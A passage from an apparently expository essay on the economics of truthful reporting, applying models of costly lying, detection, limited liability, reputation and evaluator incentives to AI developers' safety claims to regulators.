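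One remedy is to allow reports higher than the best possible truth. Kartik notes that full separation can return if the report that carries the smallest penalty for the best expert is below the top of the scale and penalties for lying are high enough. In the example with b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, no developer wants to overstate by more than 0.10. If the regulator accepted reports of up to 1.10, the developer with a perfect model could report almost 1.10, and every model would get its own number. But the regulator would then be inviting claims that everyone knows to be impossible. If the penalty were halved, the exaggeration would double, and the scale would again be too short to give every model its own number.

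A developer gains nothing by being vague if the regulator assumes the worst, at least when the developer always wants the highest possible rating. Kartik extends the model so that an expert can stay silent or give a range without penalty, provided that the range contains the truth. The regulator can respond by treating "between 0.3 and 0.6" as a claim of 0.3, the worst score in the range. As with silence, this works only if the regulator is sure that the developer knows its exact score.

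### Scales with no top, and listeners who take claims literally

Some quantities, such as a share price or the number of years a system might run without an accident, have no natural maximum. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show that if neither the truth nor the report has an upper limit, there is an outcome in which every report reveals the exact truth. Experts still exaggerate in this outcome, but because a higher number is always available, those who know different truths never have to give the same report. Even a small penalty for lying is enough, although a smaller penalty leads to more exaggeration.

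This depends on listeners knowing how much to subtract. In the same model, some listeners may be naive and take every report literally. Their presence can even replace the penalty, because an expert who exaggerates too much pushes them further than the expert wants.

Suppose a share is worth $50 and an analyst wants investors, on average, to act as if it were worth $55. If one investor in five is naive, the analyst can claim it is worth $75. The naive investor believes this and the other four work out the true value, so the average is $55. If only one in ten were naive, the analyst would have to claim $100 to get the same average. Claims can therefore become more exaggerated as naive investors become rarer, and each remaining naive investor then loses more.

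Kartik and colleagues use this to defend rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business. If every investor could discount for bias, a bank would want to reduce its conflict of interest, because the bias would only make its advice less informative. When some investors are naive, the bank profits from deceiving them and may keep the conflict. A rule that removes the conflict protects naive investors without harming sophisticated ones.

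An AI developer's safety report also has both kinds of reader. A specialist regulator may know that "extensively tested" doesn't mean much in the industry, while a customer may take it literally. A penalty that makes the phrase informative to the regulator can leave the customer misled.

### Reports measured against a private benchmark

Auditors often check a claim against something in the expert's files, such as an internal risk score or the output of a valuation model, because they can't compare it with the truth. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies experts who are penalized for departing from such a private benchmark. The expert sees both the benchmark and the truth, and the principal sees neither. For example, a developer's test suite might score its model at 0.7 when the developer knows from other evidence that the right figure is 0.6.

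The expert's report is then a compromise between the benchmark and the number that would produce the decision the expert wants. A heavy penalty keeps the report close to the benchmark, including the benchmark's errors. With a lighter penalty, the report depends more on the decision the expert wants, which itself depends on the truth because a developer with a safer model wants a wider permit. The developer also exaggerates more, but a regulator who knows the bias can subtract the average exaggeration. A lighter penalty can therefore make reports more informative.

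In Bertomeu's worked example, the truth and the benchmark's errors both follow bell curves. If the errors are typically half as large as the variation in the truth, the formulas imply that a penalty of unlimited severity leaves 20 per cent of the regulator's initial uncertainty (measured as variance), the same as if the regulator had read the benchmark directly. The remaining uncertainty falls to 11 per cent at a cost intensity of 2 and to 0.2 per cent at an intensity of 0.1. But if the cost is exactly zero, the reports are cheap talk and the regulator can learn coarse categories at best.

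The developer bears the cost of this precision. Its average exaggeration is roughly inversely proportional to the cost intensity. As the intensity approaches zero, the developer's expected cost rises without limit in the bell-curve case but approaches a fixed amount if the truth lies within a bounded range.

The near-perfect result is not enough reason for regulators to cut their fines, because it depends on three conditions. First, reports must be able to rise without limit. If the scale has a top and a bottom, Bertomeu finds that pooling can remain at both ends. Second, the expert must want a higher decision more strongly when the truth is higher. If a developer wanted the widest permit equally strongly at every level of safety, the regulator could learn nothing from the amount by which it exaggerated. Third, the expert must know the truth separately from the benchmark. If a developer's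 only evidence is its test score, its report can contain no more information than the score does, so the regulator gains nothing by loosening the link between them.

For cases other than the bell curve, Bertomeu also assumes that the principal's response to a report free of benchmark noise approaches the correct one as the cost shrinks, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Without that assumption, Bertomeu proves only that in smooth outcomes, where the principal's response rises steadily with the report, reports stay informative by at least some fixed amount no matter how small the cost is.

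Many real reports combine a number with a label, such as a price target with "buy" or a risk score with "acceptable". Bertomeu treats the label as cheap talk that the expert chooses before seeing the benchmark, and the number as costly to move. When the two sides' interests are very close, both do best with labels alone, second best with a label and a number, and worst with a number alone. The labels are already fine enough that the number adds little, and adding it changes the incentives at the boundaries between categories, so the categories have to be wider. In a numerical example where the two sides' interests are further apart, the labels are so coarse that the number adds a good deal, and both sides do better with the combination than with either alone.

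## Lies that go unproved and penalties that cannot be collected

The examples so far have mostly assumed that a false claim carries a known chance of a penalty and that the developer can pay it. In practice, victims may never connect the harm to the developer, investigators may fail to prove that its claim was false, and a small company may go bankrupt before paying much of the fine. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate wrongdoers who are not caught from wrongdoers who cannot pay, two groups that earlier writers had treated as one. The distinction matters because a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of proving a lie, but it does not add any deterrence for a developer that couldn't have paid the smaller one.

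### Raising the penalty when few lies come to light

In the running example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm has a remaining gain of 70. If one false claim in five is proved false (q = 0.2), a penalty of 350 is just enough to offset that gain. The required penalty is inversely proportional to q, so it rises to 700 at one in ten and 7,000 at one in a hundred.

The detection probability, q, can easily halve, because proving a lie takes several steps. Suppose half of all unsafe models cause problems that outsiders notice, investigators trace 80 per cent of those problems to the model, and they can prove that the developer's claim was false in half of the traced cases. Multiplying these gives q = 0.2. If developers then keep fewer records, so that investigators can prove the claim false in only a quarter of the traced cases, q falls to 0.1.

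Economists have long set fines with a similar calculation. Gary Becker (1968) and later Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2000) set the best penalty at the harm divided by the probability of detection, as Bauer (2026) recounts in *Three Ceilings*, a working paper on liability for professional work done with AI. This rule, called the enforcement multiplier, makes offenders pay for the harm on average. A listener who wants the truth instead needs liars to lose, on average, at least what they gain. For a developer that bears none of the harm of 300, the multiplier gives a fine of 1,500, three times the 500 that would make its lie unprofitable. But if the permit were worth 400, a fine of 1,500 would cost the liar only 300 on average and leave it 100 ahead.

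Dividing by an average detection rate can also make the penalty too low for some lies. Bauer credits Richard Craswell with showing that the simple multiplier is valid only if the probability of a penalty doesn't depend on the circumstances. Suppose investigators prove 30 per cent of false claims about one kind of danger and 10 per cent of false claims about another. If both are equally common, the average is 20 per cent, which gives a penalty of 350. This costs liars 105 on average in the first case but only 35 in the second, so the second kind of lie is still profitable. A developer that can choose what to lie about will choose the lie that is hardest to prove, so the regulator should base the penalty on the lowest detection rate.

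The detection rate may also change with the penalty. Bauer notes that larger stakes give claimants more reason to build a case. They also give the accused more reason to fight it. If doubling the penalty halved the chance of proving the lie, the expected penalty would stay the same.

A higher penalty need not deter honest developers any more than before if investigators also miss more honest mistakes. In the earlier example, any penalty between 500 and 10,000 deterred liars without silencing careful developers. If investigators became half as likely to prove that a claim was false, whether it was a lie or an honest mistake, the range would become 1,000 to 20,000. A regulator could then restore deterrence by doubling the fine, provided that developers could pay it.

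### Developers that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The company may build a plant that it shouldn't and spend too little on safety, because most of the possible loss would fall on others.

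Suppose a developer in the running example has reachable assets of 250, the most a court could seize. With q = 0.2, its expected penalty is at most 50, whether the official fine is 350 or 35,000. The developer's own share of the harm must offset the other 50 of its gain, so it must bear at least a sixth of the harm of 300.

| Reachable assets | Smallest share of harm needed at q = 0.1 | At q = 0.2 | At q = 0.5 |
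|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a developer is poor, better detection is the regulator's main remaining tool. Raising the probability of detection, q, from 0.2 to 0.4 would make a fine of 250 sufficient by itself. No increase in the fine could do that, because the developer could not pay the larger amount.

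Limited assets can also shrink the share of the harm that the developer bears. The expected harm of 300 might be a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing 30,000. A sixth of that disaster would be 5,000, but a developer with assets of 250 can lose only 250. Its expected loss is then 2.5, not 50. The table therefore overstates the developer's expected loss from rare catastrophes, unless the developer would suffer in some way that doesn't depend on its assets, such as injury to its own staff.

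Shavell finds that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who took proper care, than under strict liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay regardless of care. Suppose proper testing costs a developer 4 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent, and the accident would cost 100. Under strict liability, testing saves the developer 5 per cent of its assets on average, so a developer with less than 80 doesn't test. Under the negligence rule, testing removes the entire 10 per cent risk of losing everything, so a developer with assets of 40 has enough at stake to test. A regulator that deals with many small companies therefore has a further reason to excuse false safety claims that follow proper testing, provided it can judge whether the testing was proper.

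Insurance would make more money available to pay penalties, but the developers whose assets fall furthest short of the possible penalty have the least reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the person would never have paid. In Shavell's model, people who don't mind risk never buy such insurance, and those who dislike risk buy it only if their assets are above a certain level.

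Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets before letting anyone take part in a dangerous activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both rules can improve decisions but may also shut out people who should be allowed to take part. In the running example, a minimum of 350 would restore the threat against a developer that bears a tenth of the harm, but it would also exclude an honest developer with a safe model and assets of 250.

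Compulsory insurance tends to make insured parties take more care if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less if insurers can't. An insurer that covers penalties for false safety claims would have to charge liars more than honest developers. To do so, it would have to work out which developers are lying, which is the same problem the regulator has.

Companies can also deliberately keep assets out of reach. Bauer cites work by Che and Spier showing that entrepreneurs may arrange their finances to do this. A developer worth 1,000 might release its riskiest model through a subsidiary worth 250, and a regulator that looked only at the parent company would overestimate the penalty it could collect.

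### Checkers that share the expert's blind spots

Detection often fails in the cases that matter most, because the checker relies on the same tools and assumptions as the expert. If both use the same AI model to look for errors, the checker may miss the same mistakes as the expert. The errors that remain after the expert's own review are then the ones the checker is least likely to find.

Bauer models this problem for law firms, auditors, software companies and radiologists. Such firms do much of their work with AI and rely on human experts to fix it when the AI fails. Clients can't see how skilled those experts are. A skilled firm can distinguish itself by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, because it will pay less often than an unskilled one. But the client can collect only after proving that the work failed.

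Some AI errors are unique to one model, while others are shared by many models because their developers trained them on similar data. Bauer cites Kim and colleagues, who evaluated more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about a third by chance. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Bauer therefore assumes that as models improve, unique errors disappear faster than shared ones, so shared errors make up a growing proportion of those that remain.

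The chance of proving a failure, which Bauer calls effective provability, is

θ₀(1 − ξκ)

Here θ₀ is the chance of proving a failure if the reviewer shares none of the firm's blind spots, κ is the share of errors that are common, and ξ is the chance that the reviewer misses a common error because its model has the same blind spot. With θ₀ = 0.8, κ = 0.6 and ξ = 0.5, the client can prove 56 per cent of failures. If progress leaves only common errors, the share falls to 40 per cent.

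The same adjustment raises the penalty needed to deter a lie. If q starts at 0.2 and the regulator's checker has these blind spots, q falls to 0.14, and the penalty for a developer that bears a tenth of the harm rises from 350 to 500. If every error is common, q is 0.1 and the penalty is 700.

Even these figures hold only if lies are no harder to detect than other errors. Suppose a human tester tells the developer about a flaw that no AI checker can detect. The developer can hide the flaw with almost no risk, so hardly any penalty would be large enough to deter the lie.

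According to Bauer, the firm's promise must be at least the value of the work divided by effective provability, so that the client recovers the full loss on average. If the work is worth 100 and the client can prove 56 per cent of failures, the firm must promise at least 179.

Two caps limit the promise. A firm can't credibly promise more than its capital and insurance would cover, and courts in many countries won't enforce a payment far above the actual loss. Let M be the lower of these two caps, divided by the value of the work. The promise can distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones only if

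ξκ ≤ 1 − 1/(Mθ₀)

Suppose the lower cap is twice the value of the work (M = 2) and θ₀ = 0.85, which makes the right-hand side 0.412. If every remaining error is common, the promise works only if the reviewer misses no more than about 41 per cent of them because it lacks a different model. At that limit the client can prove half of all failures, so it needs a promise of twice the work's value, which is the most the firm can give. The limit would be 2 per cent if M were 1.2 and about 77 per cent if M were 5.

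Bauer's central estimate is that English courts would enforce penalties of up to three times the actual loss. For a firm able to pay £5 million, this legal cap limits the penalty on jobs worth less than about £1.7 million, while the firm's capital limits it on larger jobs. Bauer estimates that the cap in the United States is about equal to the actual loss. Since proof is never certain, no enforceable promise there could fully compensate the client on average, even with an independent reviewer.

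From January 2026, standard insurance forms let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI. Bauer estimates the effect on six types of professional work in four countries. If a reviewer shares 40 per cent of the common blind spots, credible promises are possible in 12 of the 24 combinations of work and country with insurance, but in only four without it. The figure of four assumes that every insurer applies the exclusion and that a firm's own capital is 15 per cent of its insured capacity. If that share is 25 per cent, the figure rises to ten.

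Bauer concludes that regulators should require reviewers to use a different model from the firm's, rather than concentrate on better records and forensic tools. The case for a different model is persuasive, since better tools can't reveal an error that every available reviewer overlooks. The case against concentrating on records and tools is overstated. By Bauer's own figures, if M = 2, raising θ₀ from 0.70 to 0.95 increases the tolerable amount of sharing from 29 to 47 per cent. A model from another company may also achieve less than it seems to, if both companies trained on similar data.

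Bauer's condition concerns compensation and, like the enforcement multiplier, depends on what the victim loses. Deterrence depends on what the liar gains, so the condition can fail even when a penalty would deter lying. Bauer also points out that nobody chooses an AI failure the way someone chooses to lie. In Bauer's model, the firm chooses how much human skill to maintain.

The paper is better evidence of how the three limits interact than of how tight they are. It is a working paper that Bauer wrote alone, and Bauer declares a commercial interest, having founded a compliance firm and written a practitioner book on the subject. Bauer calibrated or assumed the main numbers instead of estimating them, and nobody can observe ξ directly because firms don't disclose which models they use. Bauer also excludes work that a computer can check mechanically, such as a formal proof, because the checker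 doesn't depend on the model that produced the work.

Bauer's companion paper, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), drops the assumption that the legal cap is fixed. English courts will enforce a payment above the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest. Maintaining human skill might count as one, but only if the market rewards that skill, and the market may do so only if courts enforce large payments. If insurance disappears for long enough, the market can stop rewarding the skill and the legal cap can fall to the actual loss, where it would stay even if insurance returned. This result depends on courts recognising such an interest, and Bauer knows of no court that has.

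### When better detection leads to more lying

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) shows that a regulator who tries to catch lies before acting on them, instead of using penalties, may achieve little when the expert can commit in advance to a reporting strategy.

Suppose a testing company reports on 48 models, of which 16 are safe and 32 are unsafe. The regulator knows these totals but not which models are safe, and permits any model that is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. The company wants as many permits as possible. Before it sees the results, it commits to a rule for how often it will misreport them, and the regulator knows the rule.

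If nobody can detect lies, the company calls all 16 safe models safe and says the same of 16 unsafe ones. Half of its "safe" reports are true, which is just enough for the regulator to permit all 32 models. Suppose instead that a detector catches one lie in five. If the company still lied about only 16 models, the detector would expose about three of the lies, and the remaining reports would be more reliable than the regulator requires. The company therefore lies about 20 unsafe models. The detector catches four, and the other 16 still get permits.

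| Chance of catching a lie | Unsafe models called safe | Safe models called unsafe | Unsafe models permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 10 | 8 |

The regulator gains nothing until the detector catches more than half of all lies. By then the company is already lying about every unsafe model and can't compensate for further improvements in the same way. In general, if μ is the initial chance that a model is safe and t is the chance the regulator requires, detection helps only above

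1 − μ(1 − t)/[t(1 − μ)]

With μ = 1/3 and t = 1/2, this is 0.5. For the regulator in the earlier example, who started at 60 per cent and required 90 per cent, it would be five in six.

Above the threshold, the company also lies about safe models, hoping the detector will expose the lie. At a detection rate of 0.8, it calls ten safe models unsafe. The detector flags eight of these reports, which proves to the regulator that those models are safe. The regulator cannot tell the other two from two unsafe models that the company reported truthfully. Half of these four models are safe, so the regulator permits them all. The number of false reports rises from 32 to 40, but the regulator makes fewer mistakes.

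These results differ from the credibility condition partly because the company pays no penalty when the detector catches it lying. A lie about an unsafe model with an 80 per cent chance of winning a permit worth 100 is worth 80 on average. The detector catches one lie in five, so a penalty of 400 for each lie caught would cancel that gain. This is less than the 500 needed in the running example because the detector works before the regulator decides, so a liar who is caught is also denied the permit. The need for a penalty as well as a detector fits Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, in which verification made experts significantly more honest only when it came with a penalty.

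The company's commitment also matters. The developer in the credibility condition decides what to say after it learns the facts. Ederer and Min contrast their result with Dziuda and Salas's finding that detection reduces lying when speakers can't commit. But full commitment isn't necessary. With a detection rate of 0.2 in this example, the regulator still gains nothing if the company is bound by its rule at least 37.5 per cent of the time. Below that level, better detection benefits both sides.

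Detection is even less useful if there are three or more possible levels of safety. Ederer and Min prove that both sides then do as well without detection as with it, however good the detector is. The company can use labels that the regulator already knows to be false, so detecting the lie tells the regulator nothing new. Silence can also make detection useless. The company could say nothing about the 16 safe models and 16 of the unsafe ones, and admit that the other 16 are unsafe. It would then win its 32 permits without lying.

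### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment improved the detection of misreporting and changed what auditors gained from it. The law required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

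The regulator could strip an auditor of its certificate for filing a false report, but hardly anyone checked the reports. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements at that price. Because reports were so rarely checked, the severe penalty did little to offset the extra business an auditor could expect from a reputation for leniency.

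The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which the researchers assigned at random to a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
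- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In plants under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under each. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

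The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts by the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate audit.

In terms of the credibility condition, random assignment and central payment lowered the gain from a false report (g), repeat visits raised the chance of detection (q), and the accuracy bonus added a penalty (F) of up to 17,500 rupees per audit. But Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat visits would be a weak deterrent if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and higher pay without repeat visits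 would leave room for bribes.

The repeat visits were also better suited to catching lies than shared mistakes. The colleges used the same technology as the auditors to measure the same pollutants at the same points. If a plant had released a chemical that the standard test couldn't detect, both would have missed it.

### Evaluators whom the developer chooses and pays

When an AI developer hires an outside evaluator to assess its model, the regulator must decide whether to trust a second expert. The evaluator can gain from a false report by pleasing the developer and keeping its future business. Duflo and colleagues describe the same conflict in credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond often pays for its rating. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the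 issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Changing who hires the evaluator may do more to deter false reports than raising the penalty for them. Suppose a favourable report brings an evaluator future work worth 20, and someone repeats one assessment in five. If the evaluator bears none of the harm from a false report, the penalty must be at least 100, which a small evaluator may be unable to pay. If a public body assigned evaluators at random and paid them from a common fund, the gain from a favourable report might fall to 2, with some gain remaining perhaps because the developer could still offer favours. A penalty of 10 would then be enough.

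A repeat assessment of an AI model is also harder to interpret than a second pollution reading. Two honest evaluators may disagree because they used different prompts, gave the model different tools or spent different amounts of time. A fund that paid evaluators for agreeing with the repeat assessment would encourage them to use the same standard tests and leave out unusual findings. It would do better to have the second team use different methods, and to reward the first team for dangers the second team can confirm.

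## Reputation as the penalty

A developer too poor to pay a fine may still lose customers who stop trusting it after a false claim comes to light. The lost business is a penalty that no court has to impose or collect, and it can replace the fine, F, in the credibility condition or add to it.

### What losing trust costs

Suppose that being trusted earns a developer r more in each period than it would earn otherwise. Later income is worth less to it than income today, so it values 1 next period at δ now, where δ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. A developer that loses trust for good gives up δr next period, δ²r in the period after that, and so on. The total is

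δr/(1 − δ)

With r = 20 and δ = 0.9, the developer has 180 at stake. If one false claim in five comes to light, a liar expects to lose 36. The developer that bears a tenth of the harm expects to lose another 30, for a total of 66. It gains 100 from lying, so reputation alone doesn't make its claims credible. Adding a fine of 170 if the lie is detected would be enough, because it would raise the amount at stake from 180 to the 350 that this developer must stand to lose.

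The stake rises quickly with patience. At δ = 0.95, an expert who loses trust loses 380, and the expected loss is 76, which together with the share of the harm is enough to deter lying. But the formula assumes that the business never ends. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, calculates that at δ = 0.95, ten more periods are worth 7.62 times as much as one period now, compared with 19 times for an endless future. With ten periods left, the stake falls from 380 to 152, and lying is again the better choice for the expert.

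The formula also assumes that customers discover a lie at once and never return. At δ = 0.9, if customers take five extra periods to discover the lie, the stake drops from 180 to 106. If they discover it at once but return after five periods, the stake drops to 74.

A trusted firm must also earn more than its costs, or it has nothing to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a firm keeps its promises about product quality to protect a stream of profit that cheating would end. r is close to zero if competition pushes prices down to cost, or if customers have no alternative and will keep buying from a developer they no longer believe. Competition can therefore strengthen or weaken the penalty.

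Competition seems to have strengthened honesty among German garages. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used the German Automobile Association's nationwide checks and found less overcharging where competition was more intense. Garages overcharged more if they had little concern for reputation or were in financial trouble, as one would expect of firms with little future business to protect. Competition was not randomly assigned, however, so other differences between local markets may explain part of the pattern.

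In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic estimates from recalls and share prices that reputation accounts for 8.3 per cent of a firm's value. A company worth 1,000 would therefore have 83 at stake, and at q = 0.2 would expect to lose about 17 by lying. In Jovanovic's model, the firm's price and value recover steadily after a recall until the next defect. Customers may be less forgiving of a proven lie than of a defect, so the loss from misrepresentation could be larger. Jovanovic finds that reputation alone leaves welfare far below its attainable level, and that a tax on recalls, paired with a steady subsidy, would raise it to that level.

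The penalty also depends on how much trust a firm still has. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm invests in quality that customers can't see. If customers learn about quality only from breakdowns, firms with good reputations keep investing, and firms with bad ones stop because they have little left to lose. Most public news about safety is about failures, so reputation will tend to restrain the developers that people already trust, and regulators will need fines most for the developers that people don't trust.

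### How the threat disappears

Suppose everyone knows that a developer will close after its tenth claim. It has no future business to protect when it makes that claim, so customers ignore the claim. The developer then has no future trust to lose by lying in its ninth claim, so customers ignore that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim.

A little doubt among customers about the developer's motives can stop this collapse. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied an established firm that fights early competitors to scare off later ones. If the competitors know which of them is last, the threat fails in the same way, unless they think there is a small chance that the firm likes to fight. Similarly, if customers think a developer might be the kind that never lies, an ordinary developer benefits from appearing to be that kind, so it tells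 the truth in the early periods and becomes less reliable as the end approaches.

A very large prize has much the same effect as a last period. The developer that loses 66 by lying is tempted by any false claim worth more than 66, even if it has resisted many smaller temptations. If it thinks a single launch will decide who dominates the market, it may also expect that its customers will soon have nowhere else to go, so a lie would lose it less business.

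A developer can also start again under another name. *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) models a market in which firms that have done poorly leave and some re-enter under new names, so no active firm has a worse reputation than a newcomer. This limits the penalty to the difference between a trusted firm's income and a newcomer's. If trust is worth 20 per period to an established developer and 12 to an unknown one, the option of a new name cuts the stake from 180 to 72. Customers can restore the penalty by giving newcomers little trust, but this also reduces the income of honest newcomers.

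Names can also be sold. Wolitzky reports that in work by Mailath and Samuelson, incompetent entrants sometimes buy a highly regarded name and use up its reputation.

*How online misinformation works* (Marsili 2025) treats online misinformation as a partial breakdown of the reputational costs that keep people honest in conversation. Anonymous speakers have no reputation to lose, and operators of fake news can spread it over many sites, in one case more than 400, so that exposing one leaves the others running. People who repost a falsehood can say that they were only passing it on. The volume of material makes any one lie less likely to be noticed, which lowers q, while likes and follower counts raise the gain from a popular falsehood. Among people who already share a false belief, repeating it may even improve the speaker's standing.

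Marsili also describes ways that posting online can strengthen the penalty. A wide audience includes more people who might spot a lie, and posts stay searchable for years. The argument is largely conceptual, and Marsili calls the part about likes and follower counts conjectural, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for explaining how much misinformation there is. Marsili adds that AI-generated statements fall outside this system because a chatbot doesn't weigh its social standing before it answers, although its developer has a reputation to protect when designing it.

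### Honesty as an investment

A developer with a spotless record may be building trust so that it can mislead people when the stakes are high. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who doesn't know whether an informed speaker is a friend or an enemy and can judge only by past reliability. An enemy, who wants the opposite of what the listener wants, therefore has a reason to tell the truth on small matters until it is believed, then deceive the listener when enough is at stake. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) noted the same danger among internet sellers, who could build a reputation quickly in order to exploit it.

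Suppose an enemy could gain 10 by lying about a minor update now, or 100 by lying about a major release next period, and that every lie is discovered immediately. With δ = 0.9, the later lie is worth 90 today, so the enemy tells the truth about the update. If the major release came first, the enemy would lie immediately, because it would give up only 9.

A regulator that understands this can't automatically trust every developer that was honest about the update. Suppose 80 of 100 developers are friends, and the regulator approves a major release only if it is 90 per cent sure the developer is a friend. If all 20 enemies told the truth about the update, the regulator would be only 80 per cent sure of any developer with a clean record and would refuse them all. Enemies would then gain nothing by waiting, so they would lie about the update. But if all 20 lied, only friends would have clean records.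 The regulator would then approve any developer that had one, so an enemy that had waited would have won the full prize.

In the stable outcome, about 11 enemies lie early and nine wait, so about 90 per cent of the clean records belong to friends. The regulator approves only one clean record in nine, because any higher rate would persuade more enemies to wait. This assumes that the regulator believes claims about minor updates anyway, since little depends on them. The record separates some enemies from the friends, but the later prize is so large that the record has very little practical use.

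A clean record is stronger evidence of honesty if a dishonest developer would probably have spoiled it. Suppose the regulator again starts with an 80 per cent estimate that the developer is honest, and sees 20 past claims with no exposed lies. If a dishonest developer would have lied half the time and investigators expose one lie in five, its record had only a 12 per cent chance of staying clean, and the regulator's estimate rises to 97 per cent. If a dishonest developer would have lied about only one claim in 20, its record had an 82 per cent chance of staying clean, and the estimate rises to just 83 per cent. A regulator should therefore ask what the developer could have gained by lying in the past and whether anyone would have noticed. Years of accurate statements about minor products are weak evidence about a claim on which the company's future depends, because the developer had less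 reason to lie about those products.

A regulator can also split the large prize into stages. Suppose it divides the permit worth 100 into five, each requiring a new claim after a wider release. A liar now has to make five false claims. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of exposure, the liar loses its reputation about two times in three, and its expected loss rises from 36 to 121, which is more than the whole permit is worth. This depends on the chances being independent, because repeating a test that missed the problem the first time would add almost nothing.

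### True reports that make an evaluator look biased

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that a stronger concern for reputation, which has favoured honesty in every case so far, can also make a well-meaning adviser lie. Morris's example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is bad policy. If she says so, policymakers will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action to keep her influence, even if she cares only about good policy.

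The same can happen to an evaluator that tests AI models for a regulator. Suppose models are as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the evaluator's tests give the right answer three times in four. The regulator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the evaluator is honest and a 20 per cent chance that it secretly favours developers and always says "safe". If honest evaluators report truthfully, Morris's formulas give the following results.

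| Evaluator's first report | What the model turns out to be | Chance that the evaluator is honest | Regulator's estimate of safety if the evaluator next says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | Either | 100% | 75% |
| "Safe" | Safe | 75% | 65% |
| "Safe" | Unsafe | 50% | 58% |

Biased evaluators say "safe" more often than honest ones, so an evaluator looks less honest to the regulator when it says "safe" and more honest when it says "unsafe", whether or not the report is correct. An honest evaluator whose tests show that a model is safe therefore has a reason to call it unsafe, so that the regulator will believe the evaluator's report on the next model.

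Once honest evaluators do this, the regulator learns less from either report. Saying "safe" becomes even more suspicious and less persuasive, so biased evaluators also have less reason to say it. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough compared with the present one, the evaluator's wish to prove its honesty means the first report conveys no information at all, including about whether the evaluator is honest.

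The regulator may still benefit from considering past reports, because they help it identify biased evaluators and because concern for reputation makes those evaluators tell the truth more often. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. Reports lose all their information only when the present decision is less important than future ones, which limits the damage.

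The result also assumes that the evaluator's evidence is a private judgement. If the evaluator can later prove what its tests showed, concern for its reputation can keep it honest. An evaluator that lodges its raw results with a third party before reporting has much less to fear from an unpopular conclusion. The result also depends on the direction of the suspected bias. If the regulator suspects some evaluators of favouring developers and others of opposing them, "unsafe" no longer proves good faith, and honest evaluators can tell the truth in the simple version with two possible reports.

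### Reports shaded to look competent

An unbiased evaluator may still want to appear skilled. Suppose half of all evaluators are skilled and have tests that are right 90 per cent of the time, while the other half have tests no better than a coin toss. Evaluators don't know which kind they are. Suppose also that nine in ten models are safe, and that everyone eventually learns whether each model is safe.

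Suppose an evaluator's test gives the result "unsafe". Because unsafe models are rare and its tests are right only 70 per cent of the time on average, the model still has a 79 per cent chance of being safe. If the regulator assumes that the evaluator reports its results truthfully, a correct report raises the regulator's belief that the evaluator is skilled from 50 to 64 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to 17 per cent. The evaluator can therefore expect this rating to be 26 per cent if it reports "unsafe" and 54 per cent if it reports "safe". It reports "safe", so the regulator misses a warning that would have raised its estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe from 10 to 21 per cent.

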